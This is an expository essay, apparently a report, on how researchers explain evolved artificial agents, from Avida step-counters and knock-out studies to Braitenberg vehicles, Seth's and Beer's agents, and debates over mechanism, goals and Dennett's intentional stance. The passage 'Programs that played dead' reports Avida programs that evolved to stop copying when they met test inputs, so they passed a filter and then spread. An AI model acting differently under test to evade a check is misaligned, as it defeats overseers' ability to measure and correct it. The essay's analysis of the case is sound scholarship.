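BX and CX are memory cells. On plain food the program skips nothing, so the left turn undoes the right turn and the program steps straight ahead. On a right-turn cue it skips two instructions, including the left turn, so it steps in the new direction. BX starts at 1 and goes up by one either way, so after 127 steps it reaches 128, matches CX, and the loop ends. Code after the loop includes four more turns of 45 degrees, which together make a half-turn and presumably send the program back the way it came.

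The number that determines when the program turns back is therefore the position of an instruction in its own code. This number works because both right-turn paths in the experimenters' training set happened to have 127 steps left after the third turn. The program stores no information about the end of the path or what lies beyond it.

On a left-turn cue, the program runs the same loop but skips four instructions, including the step forward, so it turns on the spot while BX counts up to 4. Later code makes four more turns, which leaves the program facing the correct way to continue. It would be hard to tell from the behaviour alone that one loop counts steps on some paths and turns on others.

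Traces of larger programs quickly become too long to read. Krawiec and Swan searched them automatically by training a simple classifier to predict the correct answer from the intermediate states of a program that often answered incorrectly. They then gave extra credit to programs whose intermediate states made the answer easy to predict. They tested the method on 12 versions of six programming tasks, such as checking whether a list is sorted. On most versions, it succeeded more often than standard genetic programming, in many cases several times as often. Some programs had evidently computed useful information that their final output did not reflect.

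That result also shows that a trace can reveal information in memory without showing that the agent uses it, as with the speed-following register in Kelly and colleagues' agent. To find out whether the agent uses the information, researchers have to interfere with the program.

### Knock-outs

In a knock-out, the investigator disables one part and sees what behaviour is lost. In the corridor, disabling either the WRITE or the READ in program B lowers its score from 1.0 to 0.5, so both are necessary. Suppose another program writes the lamp's side to two memory cells and reads the second only if the first is empty. Disabling either WRITE alone leaves the score at 1.0. An investigator who tested one instruction at a time would conclude that neither WRITE mattered, although the program can't do the task without memory.

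In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues studied Avida programs that had evolved to perform EQU, an operation that compares two strings of 32 bits and marks the positions where they agree. Their main example had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of them eliminated EQU. In another program only 17 instructions seemed to be necessary, fewer than the 19 in the shortest program the researchers could write by hand. That evolved program turned out to contain partly redundant code, which the researchers had missed by disabling only one instruction at a time. They therefore treat such counts as minimum estimates.

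The answer also depends on what the investigator measures. Grabowski and colleagues knocked out each of the 16 instructions in the counting loop and recorded whether the program could still complete its task. Six were necessary on both kinds of path, six only on right-turn paths, two only on left-turn paths, and two on neither. The instruction that adds 1 to BX was not among those necessary on right-turn paths, even though the program counts its steps on those paths. The trace shows that without this instruction, the program wandered off the right-turn path but left the loop for another reason, and so still copied itself. The test counted this as success, even though the program earned a much smaller bonus.

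Aharonov-Barki and colleagues got a cleaner result with foraging agents. Successful agents switched between exploring, when they walked in straight lines and ignored anything off to the side, and grazing, when they stayed in a small area and turned to inspect objects on either side. They held individual neurons at a fixed value while the rest of the network ran normally, and found one that controlled the switch. They call it a command neuron, after cells in crayfish, sea slugs and other animals that trigger whole patterns of behaviour. The table shows the results for one agent that had no position sensor.

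| | Normal | Neuron held active | Neuron held silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to reach the food zone | 55.7 | 53.5 | 113.8 |
| Steps to return after leaving it | 24.2 | 93.7 | 15.2 |
| How often the agent turns to an object at its side | 22.5% | 17.1% | 30.1% |

With the neuron active, the agent found the food zone quickly but was slow to return after leaving. With the neuron silent, it was slow to find the zone but quick to return. The normal agent came fairly close to the faster time on both measures because the neuron was usually active outside the zone and silent inside it.

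A map of the command neuron's activity can make an agent look as if it knows where the food zone is, even when that activity depends on how recently the agent ate. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues told these cases apart by moving the food. Agents with a position sensor, whose command neurons responded to location, went on grazing in the old corner and scored almost nothing. In agents without the sensor, the map moved with the food. Eating silenced the neuron for about five steps on average, which gave the agent a short memory of its last meal. These agents kept grazing as long as they kept finding food, and soon went exploring when they didn't.

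Aharonov-Barki and colleagues then replaced the neuron with a simple model of it. The model went silent after each meal and became active again at random, with a probability that depended on whether the agent sensed a wall. With the best pair of probabilities, the agent scored 0.39, compared with 0.42 for the best evolved agent. This is stronger evidence than a knock-out alone, because it shows that the proposed mechanism is nearly sufficient for the behaviour, not only that the neuron is necessary.

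Knocking out neurons one at a time missed their combined effect. In one agent with an unusually simple network, holding any single internal neuron other than the command neuron at its average value made no significant difference to the score, yet the combined activity of those neurons determined when the command neuron became active again. Some of the randomness also came from outside the agent. Removing all the poison reduced performance by 10%, because the agent had evolved to rely on the irregular signals that poison produced.

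Other agents, whose food zone was in the middle of the grid, evolved to search it diagonally. They also seemed to switch between behaviors, but no single command neuron was responsible.

### Following the line of ancestors

If the computer saves every ancestor, researchers can find the change that raised the score. Lenski and colleagues started from a program of 50 instructions that could only copy itself. They rewarded nine logical operations, with larger rewards for harder ones. In 23 of 50 populations, some program eventually performed EQU, the hardest of the nine.

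In their main example, EQU appeared at the 111th step, counting only generations in which a child differed from its parent. Of those 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 left it unchanged and 18 lowered it. One of the most harmful steps came immediately before EQU appeared, destroying a simpler operation and cutting fitness by more than half. To find out whether EQU depended on that mutation or the next one had simply outweighed its harm, the researchers reversed only the harmful mutation in the first program that performed EQU. The program could no longer perform EQU, so the mutation had been necessary for it in that program.

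A lineage shows only one possible route, so Lenski and colleagues varied the rewards and ran evolution again to see what was necessary. When they withheld the reward for one or two of the simpler operations, EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations, including some for every choice of withheld rewards. When they rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50. Evolving EQU therefore required rewards for some simpler operations, but not for any particular one. The write-and-read pair in the corridor poses the same problem on a smaller scale.

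The step-counter evolved just as indirectly. Movement appeared within the first seven generations and nearly doubled fitness. The instructions for sensing a cell and skipping ahead were in place by about generation 360 but brought no immediate benefit. Part of the counting code appeared over a thousand generations later and at first lowered fitness by about 3%. The loop reached its final form after some 8,700 generations, but the program still could not handle right-turn paths. It gained that ability about 900 generations later, when a mutation inserted one instruction before the loop and so moved the instruction that looks up its own position to number 128.

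That insertion raised the score by changing the number an existing loop counted to. Someone who looked only for the beneficial mutation might conclude that the insertion contained the counter, so researchers need to read the ancestry together with an execution trace.

Crossover, which combines code from two parents, makes ancestry harder to follow. In these Avida experiments each program has one parent, so there is a single line of ancestors back to the start. With crossover, a program can have up to 1,024 ancestors ten generations back, and its code may come from any of them. The researcher then has to track individual pieces of code as well as whole programs.

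### Knowing all the code without understanding it

These methods worked on the step-counter because the crucial loop was short. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen (2012), in *Understanding non-modular functionality*, argue that such methods can fail even when the whole program is known. Their example, from a book by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, is Robby, a simulated robot that picks up cans on a 10-by-10 grid.

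Robby sees its own square and the four next to it. Each can be empty, contain a can or be a wall, which makes 3⁵ = 243 possible situations. The evolved program is a list of 243 moves, one for each situation, with no hidden code and no memory. When Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen evolved such robots, the best scored 480 points, compared with 420 for a human-written strategy. *Evolution and Modularity* (Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen, 2013) gives the human-written strategy's score as 440, still below 480.

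A highly evolved Robby sometimes stands on a can and walks away without picking it up. Robby can't remember where it has seen cans, so it uses this one as a marker. Suppose there is a can under it, one to the west and one to the east. If it picks up the middle can and goes west, it can no longer see the eastern can, and nothing leads it back. If it leaves the middle can in place, it will still see that can from the west and be able to return to it. Robby also follows the walls when most of the grid is empty, which Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen compare to a vacuum cleaner.

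Their argument defines understanding something as being able to answer questions about what would happen if it were different. Explaining a system by its parts means answering such questions from knowledge of the parts, for example by saying what would happen if one of them changed. This is possible only if changing one part leaves the roles of the others mostly the same, or alters them in ways that can be tracked. Systems with this property are called modular. Evolution can produce systems that aren't modular, because selection rewards the performance of the whole, whether or not each part has a separate job. Explaining such a system by its parts can fail even if every part is known.

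Robby's marker strategy shows why a rule's contribution can't be measured in isolation. Take two rules: "leave the can if there are cans on both sides" and "if there is a can next to you, go to it". Suppose, for illustration, that Robby scores 400 with neither rule, 370 with only the first, because it abandons cans, 405 with only the second, and 450 with both. The first rule then lowers the score by 30 points when the second is absent and raises it by 45 when the second is present. In the real Robby, the marker strategy is spread over many of the 243 rules, which also serve the wall-following strategy, so changing one strategy disturbs the other. The surroundings also matter, since adding a few walls at random places made the robot's score collapse.

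Anyone can look up the rule that determines what Robby will do in a given square, but they can't tell from the list of rules how changing one would affect the strategy or the score.

Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen's argument is also about what evolution can produce, and they stress that their conclusion is conditional. The other cases are mixed. In Lenski and colleagues' main example, 22 of the 35 instructions necessary for EQU were also necessary for simpler operations, which is the kind of overlap Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen describe. The step-counter has this overlap too, since its count depends on how many instructions come before the loop, yet Grabowski and colleagues explained it. The command neuron has a clear function, though nothing required the network to contain such a part.

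### Do changing tasks produce tidier programs?

Evolution may produce tangled designs partly because of how researchers set the task. *Evolution of Modularity*, a forum post based on a chapter of Uri Alon's textbook, describes how Nadav Kashtan and Alon evolved logic circuits under two regimes. With a fixed task, the circuits were highly non-modular. In the other regime, the task changed every 20 generations but kept mostly the same sub-tasks. For example, a circuit might first have to detect whether the first two inputs differ *and* the last two differ, then whether the first two differ *or* the last two do. These circuits evolved separate parts that matched the sub-tasks, and they reached a given level of performance faster than circuits with a fixed task.

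A likely reason is that a circuit with separate parts can adapt to the new version by changing one connection, while a tangled circuit has to change in many places. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, later found both effects in a model simple enough to solve mathematically, so the effects don't depend on the details of one simulation.

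This counts against any claim that evolved programs are bound to be unreadable. Robby's task stayed the same in every generation, as did the tasks of most agents in this report. But changing the task does not reliably solve the problem. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen tried it on Robby, first with no walls, then with walls around the grid and finally with obstacles as well. The robots learned faster, but the population often lost so much variety that it never found the best strategy for the final task. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, a 2015 study, describes a model of gene networks with an alternating target. Modularity did not increase under any combination of settings, or in a variant where only half of the target alternated.

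Researchers can also penalise connections while a network is evolving. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes an experiment in which Clune and colleagues evolved networks to recognise patterns on the left and right of a simple artificial retina. Selection for performance alone produced non-modular networks, but modular ones evolved when selection also favoured fewer connections. Penalising connections can therefore improve the chances of evolving a network that researchers can understand, though it doesn't help with a program that has already evolved.

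### Is the limit in the program or in the reader?

A defender of mechanistic explanation can reply that the mechanistic account is still true even if human limits keep people from following how Robby's rules combine. Those rules and the layout of the grid fully determine what Robby does, apart from any moves it makes at random.

Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen say there is nothing mysterious about evolved designs, and they suggest treating a person and a computer together as the one who understands them. This is quite practical for Robby. Each of the 243 rules has six alternatives, so a computer can simulate all 1,458 ways to change one rule. It can also simulate the roughly one million ways to change two. Beyond that, there are soon too many combinations to test them all, though the computer can still check any one of them by running the changed program.

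Whether this is understanding depends on the definition. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen judge understanding by whether someone can give correct answers, not by whether they have a shorter description. By that standard, a person with a simulator understands Robby. Someone who expects an explanation to show why the answers come out as they do will find a million simulated scores unsatisfying. I think the reply is right on the narrower point that being unable to summarise a mechanism is no evidence that anything else is at work. But on this reply, a true account of the parts may still be of little use to a person without a computer, so other descriptions could be useful.

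### Picking the most striking agent

Researchers naturally write about the agents that surprise them. Grabowski and colleagues say plainly that step-counting evolved in only one of their 50 populations, and that they present it as proof that it can evolve. Readers can easily miss this and conclude that evolved programs tend to count their steps.

When researchers choose which agent to study, they also make coincidences look meaningful. Suppose 2% of runs produce an agent whose behaviour resembles some clever human habit by chance. The probability that at least one of 50 runs does so is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. That probability is higher if any of several habits would have impressed the researcher. Readers can allow for this if the researcher reports the number of runs and what the others produced. Testing the chosen agent on new trials also helps, because a lucky score is unlikely to repeat.

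The name researchers give a strategy is also a problem. Andre wrote of "mental models", and Aharonov-Barki and colleagues say that a forager "knows" it is in a food zone as long as it keeps finding food. They put "knows" in quotation marks, but other people tend to drop the marks when they retell the result. Atkin and Cohen's "proportional reduction" is a safer name because it describes the rule the robot follows without implying anything about why the robot follows it.

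"Step-counting" is a partly accurate description. It fits the right-turn paths in the training set, where the program adds 1 for each step. But a person who can count steps can also count them on a longer path or one that turns left. This program turned back too early on the lengthened path, and on left-turn paths it used the same loop to count turns instead of steps.

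## The view that the mechanism is enough

Grabowski and colleagues traced the step-counter's loop and could then explain, without mentioning goals, why the agent turned back after 127 steps. People who hold that the mechanism is enough think every evolved agent can be explained this way. They accept phrases like "looking for food" as shorthand, but deny that they add anything to an explanation based on the agent's workings and history.

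### Nothing left for a goal to explain

Program B is the corridor program that stores the lamp's side in a memory cell. The program, the agent's body, its surroundings and any random numbers the program uses together determine every event in a trial. Anyone who knew all of these could predict which way the agent would turn. Adding "it wants to turn the correct way" would not change the prediction.

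The record of the run can be used to answer the separate question of why the agent has this program. An ancestor acquired a matching write and read, and selection spread its descendants. This all happened before the turn, which matters to the mechanist because a goal-based description seems to explain an act by its later outcome. The mechanist can instead use the record of selection to explain the turn by earlier outcomes, which are the correct turns that the program's ancestors made.

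The argument has four steps:

1. The program, the body and the surroundings (with any random numbers) fix every action.
2. Variation and selection explain why that program exists.
3. A goal would explain something further only if it made a difference to the actions, or to the program's existence, that steps 1 and 2 leave out.
4. Steps 1 and 2 leave out no such difference, so a goal explains nothing further.

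For a simulated agent, the first two steps are hard to deny. The computer runs nothing except the program and the simulator, and it can save every generation. Step 3 is easier to dispute because it assumes that an explanation has to add a cause. Someone who thinks goal-based descriptions explain by capturing a pattern that many mechanisms share won't accept that. But several well-known agents support the narrower claim that behaviour can seem to call for a motive and still come from parts that contain nothing like one.

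### Braitenberg's vehicles

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg gave the simplest examples in his 1984 book *Vehicles*, which describes imaginary machines. One of the early ones has two light sensors at the front and two wheels at the back. Each wheel has its own motor, and each sensor is wired to a different motor.

Suppose a lamp stands ahead and to the left, so that the left sensor reads 6 and the right sensor reads 4. The sensors can be connected to the wheels in four ways, because both wires can go to the wheel on their own side or both can cross over, and more light can make the wheels turn faster (speed = reading) or slower (speed = 10 − reading).

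| Wiring | Left wheel | Right wheel | What the vehicle does | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same side, faster in light | 6 | 4 | Turns away from the lamp and slows down in the dark | Fear |
| Crossed, faster in light | 4 | 6 | Turns towards the lamp and hits it at speed | Aggression |
| Same side, slower in light | 4 | 6 | Turns towards the lamp and comes to rest near it | Love |
| Crossed, slower in light | 6 | 4 | Slows down near the lamp, then turns away and speeds up | Exploring |

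Braitenberg's fearful and aggressive vehicles differ in where two wires end, though an observer who saw only their behaviour would probably expect a much larger difference inside. He thought that people who watch a machine from outside tend to overestimate how complicated it is.

Braitenberg's vehicles are thought experiments, and he chose the wiring himself. They show that looking afraid is poor evidence of a state of fear, but not that a more complicated agent could do without such states. De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble (2007) still take the challenge seriously in *Beyond persons*, because if simple agents need only a mechanistic explanation, someone may ask whether any agent needs more.

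### Choosing between food and water

Seth (1998), in *Evolving action selection and selective attention without actions, attention, or selection*, took Braitenberg's design and let evolution set the connections. An animal needs food, water and safety, and often can't pursue all three at once. Researchers who study animal behaviour call the question of how it comes to do one thing and not another "action selection". Many models answer it with a mechanism that compares options such as "find food" and "avoid danger" and picks one. Seth asked whether an agent needs such a mechanism.

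His simulated agent has two wheels and, on each side, one sensor each for food, water and traps. Three links run from each sensor straight to the wheel on the same side, for a total of 18. There are no neurons, the links are not connected to one another, and all of them are always active. Each link turns a sensor reading into a number, and the sum of the numbers reaching a wheel sets its speed.

The agent also has two batteries that each start at 200 and lose one unit per time step. Food refills one battery, water refills the other, and a trap kills the agent. Its score is the average of (battery 1 + battery 2)/400 over a life of up to 800 steps. The battery levels can change what a link does, and evolution determined which battery affected which link.

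A simplified, hypothetical case shows how links can produce a choice. Seth's sensors read 20% higher on the side nearer the object. Put food on the agent's left and water equally far away on its right. The food sensors might read 60 on the left and 50 on the right, and the water sensors 50 and 60. Suppose each food link slows its wheel by *a* times its reading, and each water link slows its wheel by *b* times its reading:

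slowing of the left wheel = 60a + 50b

slowing of the right wheel = 50a + 60b

The left wheel slows by 10(a − b) more than the right one, so the agent turns left, towards the food, whenever *a* is larger than *b*. If a low food battery raises *a* and a low water battery raises *b*, the agent heads for whichever it has less of. No part of the agent stands for "get food" or "get water", or picks between them, although a critic could say that adding the numbers together amounts to a comparison.

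After 430 generations, the best agents behaved much as an animal might. Seth put one between three items of food and three of water, with both its batteries at 100. It collected all the food, then went back for all the water. When he dropped a trap in front of an agent heading for food, it steered round the trap and still reached the food. An agent would also leave its route to water to pick up nearby food, and did so less often the further away the food was.

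Seth repeated the trap experiment 20 times at each of ten starting battery levels. Agents with full batteries usually avoided the trap, and agents with low batteries often ran into it. A low battery changes the output of some links, and the links' combined output then turns the wheels less sharply. An observer could easily describe this as a hungry agent paying less attention to danger.

The evolved links were less tidy than *a* and *b*. All of them, including the links from the trap sensors, depended on one battery or the other. In each group of three, such as the food links, some depended on the food battery and some on the water battery. The activities an observer would name therefore don't correspond to separate sets of links. Seth argues that nobody should have expected them to, because evolution shaped all the links at once by their joint effect. An engineer would probably have written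 separate routines for finding food and finding water, and so built the observer's categories into the agent.

Seth concludes that behaviour and mechanism are different kinds of thing. *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* quotes his definition of behaviour as "observed ongoing agent–environment interactivity". Seth includes the word "observed" deliberately, because moving one's limbs in water counts as swimming only if an observer classifies it that way. He says another observer might call it underwater yoga.

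Seth's result shows that an agent can make sensible choices without a part that chooses. It doesn't show that agents in general lack such a part, and Seth doesn't claim that his design is the best way to control an agent. He also made the problem easier by giving the agent sensors that already distinguished food, water and traps. The agent also has internal states, since its battery levels reflect what it lacks. Someone who thinks goals are internal states could ask whether a battery level is a very simple goal.

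### Beer's circle-catcher

*The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (Beer, 2003) analyses in detail an agent that has neurons, unlike Seth's. The agent also has to tell circles from diamonds, a task on which a critic might expect the mechanistic approach to fail. It moves left and right along a line while the shapes fall towards it one at a time. Seven distance sensors point upwards in a narrow fan and feed five interconnected neurons, which drive two motor neurons. During evolution, an agent scored well by ending up close under the circles and far from the diamonds.

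Beer described the agent with dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how a system's state changes over time. His model has 16 equations: 14 for the neurons and one each for the object's height and sideways position relative to the agent. The last of these is

dx/dt = 5(m₁ − m₂)

where *x* is the object's sideways position relative to the agent, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the outputs of the two motor neurons. The agent's movement changes what its sensors register, and this changes its next movement. Beer therefore attributes the behaviour to the brain, body and environment together, and not to any one of them.

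The best agent first centres itself under the object, then moves from side to side beneath it. Under a circle, these movements shrink until the agent stops. Under a diamond, they begin much the same way, but around the second change of direction the agent makes a large movement away. It scored 99.83% on the 24 trials used during evolution and 97.08% on 10,000 new ones. Beer explains this behaviour without referring to separate parts that detect circles and diamonds, as de Pinedo-Garcia and Noble point out.

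Some of the agent's failures strengthen the mechanist's case. Beer made the left and right halves of the network mirror images of each other. Suppose a diamond falls exactly above the agent's centre, and the two halves start in the same state. The left and right sensors then always give the same readings, so *m*₁ always equals *m*₂ and *dx/dt* stays at zero. The agent stays where it is and catches the diamond, although the description "it avoids diamonds" predicts that it will move away.

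The agent also did worse with circles that started at certain positions to either side, between those used in the 24 trials during evolution. This is unsurprising, because no ancestor had lost points during selection for missing a circle there.

Beer uses his results to question whether cognitive science needs the ideas of internal representation and computation. He doesn't present those results as a case against goals, and his introduction describes agents acting in ways that suit their "long-term goals". His analysis supports the claim that the mechanism is enough for this agent, but he doesn't make the general claim about goals.

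### Programs that played dead

Deceit seems harder to explain without a goal than most behaviour, because a deceiver hides something in order to get something. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a case in Avida that looks a lot like deceit.

Charles Ofria was studying how Avida's self-copying programs cope with high mutation rates. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he could study their resistance to harmful mutations separately. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

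Copying rates stayed level for a while, then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, whereas the inputs in the normal environment varied. Evolution had produced programs that stopped copying themselves when they received the test inputs. These programs passed the test, returned to the population and copied themselves faster than their parents had.

The mechanist's explanation needs only a filter and a difference that a program can detect. Compare three kinds of mutant:

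| Mutant | In the test | In the population |
|---|---|---|
| No faster than its parent anywhere | Passes | Spreads no faster than before |
| Faster everywhere | Deleted | Never gets there |
| Faster, but stops copying on the test inputs | Passes | Spreads |

Only the last kind both survives and spreads. If it copied itself 10% faster than the others and began as one program in 1,000, it would outnumber them after about 73 generations. It needs only an instruction that stops copying when a certain number comes in, not any information about Ofria, his purposes or what happens to mutants that fail.

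The next result is harder to explain as deceit. Ofria gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one, so the inputs no longer distinguished the two. Copying rates kept rising. Programs had evolved that performed the rate-boosting tasks only on some of the random inputs. A program that happened not to perform a task during the test would pass, and could benefit from performing it afterwards.

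A rough calculation shows why this worked. If a program performs the task with probability *p*, it passes the test with probability 1 − *p* and later gains an advantage in proportion to *p*. The product p(1 − p) is zero if a program never or always performs the task, and highest at *p* = ½. The programs did not recognise the test or hide anything from it. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

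However, Lehman and colleagues report the case as an anecdote from the researcher involved and don't trace the instructions that stopped the copying. The filter explains why such programs would spread, but not how any particular program worked. A full mechanistic explanation would need a trace and knock-outs, like those for the step-counter.

### The objection: what is the agent doing?

So far the mechanist has explained behaviour that someone had already described. De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble think that describing the behaviour brings back goals, or something close to them. Beer sets out to explain how an agent catches circles and avoids diamonds. Neither activity appears in his equations, and de Pinedo-Garcia and Noble doubt that anyone could make sense of the behaviour from the equations alone. Someone has to look at the whole agent in its surroundings to know which of its many movements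 need explaining. The mechanistic explanation can't replace that description of the behaviour if it relies on it.

De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble borrow an example from the philosopher John McDowell. If someone asks why a frog stuck out its tongue, one answer is that it was trying to catch what it saw as a fly. A further question is how the frog's eyes and nerves produced the movement. For de Pinedo-Garcia and Noble, the nerves make catching flies possible, but no one can learn from an account of the nerves that the frog was catching flies.

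For Beer's agent, "catching" a circle can just mean being close beneath it when it lands, which can be measured as a distance without referring to a goal. An observer's interest can determine what needs explaining without becoming part of the explanation. Astronomers explain eclipses because of how they look from Earth, but the explanation doesn't give the moon a goal of covering the sun.

"Deferring a task" is harder to explain without goals. An agent can do a task correctly or incorrectly, and a deferred task is one it has yet to do. A stone that rolls down a hill after a delay hasn't deferred anything. Calling the turn in the corridor a deferred task may therefore imply a standard that the turn is supposed to meet, which seems to be another way of attributing a goal to the agent.

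### Functional analysis and mechanism sketches

Philosophers of psychology have debated a version of this problem for decades. In 1983, Robert Cummins proposed that psychologists explain a complex ability through functional analysis, which breaks it down into simpler abilities and shows how these are organised. In the corridor, for example, the agent might be described as registering which side the lamp is on, keeping that information until the fork, and using it to turn. This description is true of both program B and program C, but it doesn't specify whether a memory cell or the agent's position keeps the information.

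Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued in 2011 that a functional analysis is an unfinished mechanistic explanation, or "mechanism sketch", which describes what happens but leaves out the parts that do it. Adding the missing parts, such as the memory cell or the wall, turns the sketch into an ordinary mechanistic explanation. If they are right, a mechanist can find the phrase "keeping the information until the fork" useful and still say that it only stands in for parts not yet described.

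Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, defends part of this claim. A common objection is that a functional analysis can hold for many different mechanisms, so it must be more than a sketch of any one of them. She accepts this objection for explanations of general types of behaviour and for explanations of why one thing happened rather than another.

Her example of the latter is a memory experiment by the psychologist Saul Sternberg. He showed people a list of digits, then a single digit, and asked whether it had been on the list. They took as long to answer "yes" as "no". Someone who checks a six-digit list one digit at a time and stops at a match will make 3.5 checks on average when the digit is there and six when it isn't, so "yes" answers should be faster. Someone who always checks the whole list makes six checks either way. The equal times therefore suggest that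 people check the whole list, which explains the result without mentioning any part of the brain.

Rumana thinks Piccinini and Craver's claim still holds for a complete explanation of a single piece of behaviour, which has to include everything that made a difference to it. That includes the memory cell in a trial of program B and the wall in a trial of program C. "The agent kept the information" would leave out both of these details.

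### Does the task lie outside the mechanism?

But she argues that functional analysis may involve the task, which no account of the parts contains. When Sternberg's participants answered correctly, there was a need to explain both why they pulled a particular lever and how pulling it came to meet the conditions for a correct answer. Those conditions depended on what the marks on the paper meant, which numbers were on the list and what Sternberg had told people to do, none of which is part of the mechanism inside a participant.

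The conditions for correctness can't push anyone's hand, as Rumana acknowledges. Her suggestion is that the correct answer and the actual answer both depend on the same concrete situation, by separate routes that line up. In the corridor it would look like this:

```
                 scoring rule
              ┌───────────────────────> "left" is the correct turn
lamp on left ─┤
              └───────────────────────> the agent turns left
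                 sensor, memory, wheels
```

A mechanistic explanation covers the lower route. On Rumana's account, a functional analysis covers how the two routes correspond. It shows how each element of the task has a counterpart in the mechanism, such as a process that registers which digits are on the paper. The mechanism can also have details the task doesn't require, such as checking the rest of the list after finding a match.

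Rumana concludes that functional analysis is a separate kind of explanation if tasks exist independently of the mechanisms that perform them, but that Piccinini and Craver's argument succeeds if a task is only what a mechanism does, or what selection favoured it for doing. She prefers the first view but doesn't claim to have proved it, and she recognises that many philosophers of science will distrust abstract things like conditions for correctness.

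Her argument threatens the claim that the mechanism explains everything, but even if she is right, it gives little support to the view that program B has a goal. The standard in her account belongs to the task, and she says it doesn't depend on the commitments of the person performing it. She also argues that a functional analysis of correct responses doesn't need to treat any part of the mechanism as representing something it could get wrong.

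### The mechanist's reply, tried on programs B and C

The mechanist can try to define the task without goals in two ways. One is to use the experimenter's score, which is how tasks usually enter artificial evolution. Husbands, Harvey and colleagues (1997), who evolved robot controllers, note in *Artificial Evolution* that the experimenter has to include the desired behaviour in the scoring, directly or indirectly, but needn't assume anything about how a robot will achieve it. For the corridor, the task is then whatever earns a point, so programs B and C both perform it.

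Mechanists can accept that the goal has only moved from the agent to the experimenter, since nobody in this dispute denies that people have goals. The scoring code, not the experimenter's intentions, acted on the programs, and it would have picked the same parents if someone had typed it in by accident.

The other way is to use bare input and output. Nothing in this description mentions a score:

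| Lamp at the start | Turn at the fork |
|---|---|
| Left | Left |
| Right | Right |

"Deferred" can also have a purely causal meaning. The turn is deferred if switching the lamp to the other side at the start would have switched the turn, even though the lamp is dark when the agent reaches the fork. Programs B and C pass this test, but Program A fails because it always turns left. The stone on the hill can pass a similar test if a nudge at the top determines which side of a tree it rolls past at the bottom. A mechanist who uses this definition has to accept that deferral is common and not especially mental.

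The reply is therefore right on the main point. One can describe what programs B and C do, including the delay before they do it, and explain each turn by the program's parts, without ascribing a goal to either. The reply also explains what the programs share in the training trials, where they have the same table of inputs and outputs and earn the same score.

Each definition has a weakness. A definition based only on inputs and outputs cannot count anything as a mistake. By that definition, the program that writes and reads correctly but always turns to the wrong side flawlessly performs the task of turning away from the lamp. If program B's memory cell sometimes lost its contents, the table would only need to include some probabilities. Saying that either program goes wrong requires the score or some other standard.

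The score allows for mistakes, but the standard for them lies wholly outside the agent. If the experimenter reversed the scoring rule overnight, every turn program B made the next day would be wrong, although the program hadn't changed. Rumana could reasonably say that this supports her, since what counts as correct doesn't depend on the mechanism. The mechanist can answer that the scoring rule is a concrete piece of code, and that the two routes in the diagram match because selection removed the programs in which they didn't. Rumana might reply that this explains how the match arose but not what it consists in. For a rule as simple as the corridor's, it is hard to see what more there is to explain about that once someone has written down the rule and traced the program.

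Neither definition determines what the same task would be in a new setting. The table's two rows don't cover a corridor with two lamps lit or an open field with no fork. Knowing the mechanisms helps predict what a program will do in such places, for example that program C will get lost without a wall to follow. But whether program C has then failed at its old task or met a situation the task didn't cover depends on how someone chooses to extend the table or the score.

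The reply is weakest where there is no score. Bejjani and colleagues' agents went ashore for biomass in a world without a fitness function. A mechanist can list what the agents sense, how they move, which of them leave copies and which die after wandering inland, without saying that any of them failed. A mechanist will be content to drop the word "failed", but anyone who wants to keep it has to find a standard for failure elsewhere, either in the agents themselves or in what selection had favoured in their ancestors.

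## The view that goal descriptions capture a pattern the mechanism leaves out

Programs B and C both turn to the side where the lamp was, although B relies on a memory cell and C on a wall. Someone could trace every instruction in both programs without identifying this shared pattern, yet anyone who knows it can predict the next thousand turns of either program without reading its code. Supporters of the pattern view think that goal descriptions are justified when they capture regularities like this one with much less effort than a description of the mechanism would take. The view comes mainly from Daniel Dennett's work on the intentional stance, and two groups of researchers have since turned it into formulas.

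### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. From the physical stance, you follow the electrical signals through the hardware. From the design stance, you assume the hardware works as intended and follow the program. From the intentional stance, you treat the computer as a rational player that wants to win, so you work out its best move and expect it to play that move.

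In an early paper, *Intentional Systems*, Dennett says that predicting the computer's moves from its physical state would work in principle but would be a pointless and herculean labour. People mostly use the physical stance when something has broken, for example to predict that an unplugged computer won't respond. The intentional stance takes far less work but is riskier, because the computer may not play the best move.

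Researchers mostly explain evolved agents from the design stance, since they trace instructions rather than transistors. But Dennett's most impressive examples compare goal descriptions with physical ones, and a mechanist who reads the code already avoids most of the work a physical description would require.

### When a pattern is real

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every data point, even if nobody has found that description. For example, a picture made of 900 black and white dots takes 900 bits to describe dot by dot. If the picture shows five black bars with a few dots wrong, it takes fewer bits to give the rule for the bars and list the exceptions.

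Noise reduces the saving. If 1% of the dots are wrong, the best possible code needs about 73 bits to correct the bars. If 25% are wrong, it needs about 730 bits, and at 50% it needs all 900 bits, so the bars no longer help. But people often don't care about the exceptions, and they can use the bars to guess the next dot, accept some wrong guesses, and still do much better than chance.

Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on, and any other cell turns off. The cells never move, but some groups of them reappear one square further along every few ticks. Players call the simplest of these groups a glider. Enough gliders and other such groups can make up a general-purpose computer of, by one estimate, about 10¹³ cells.

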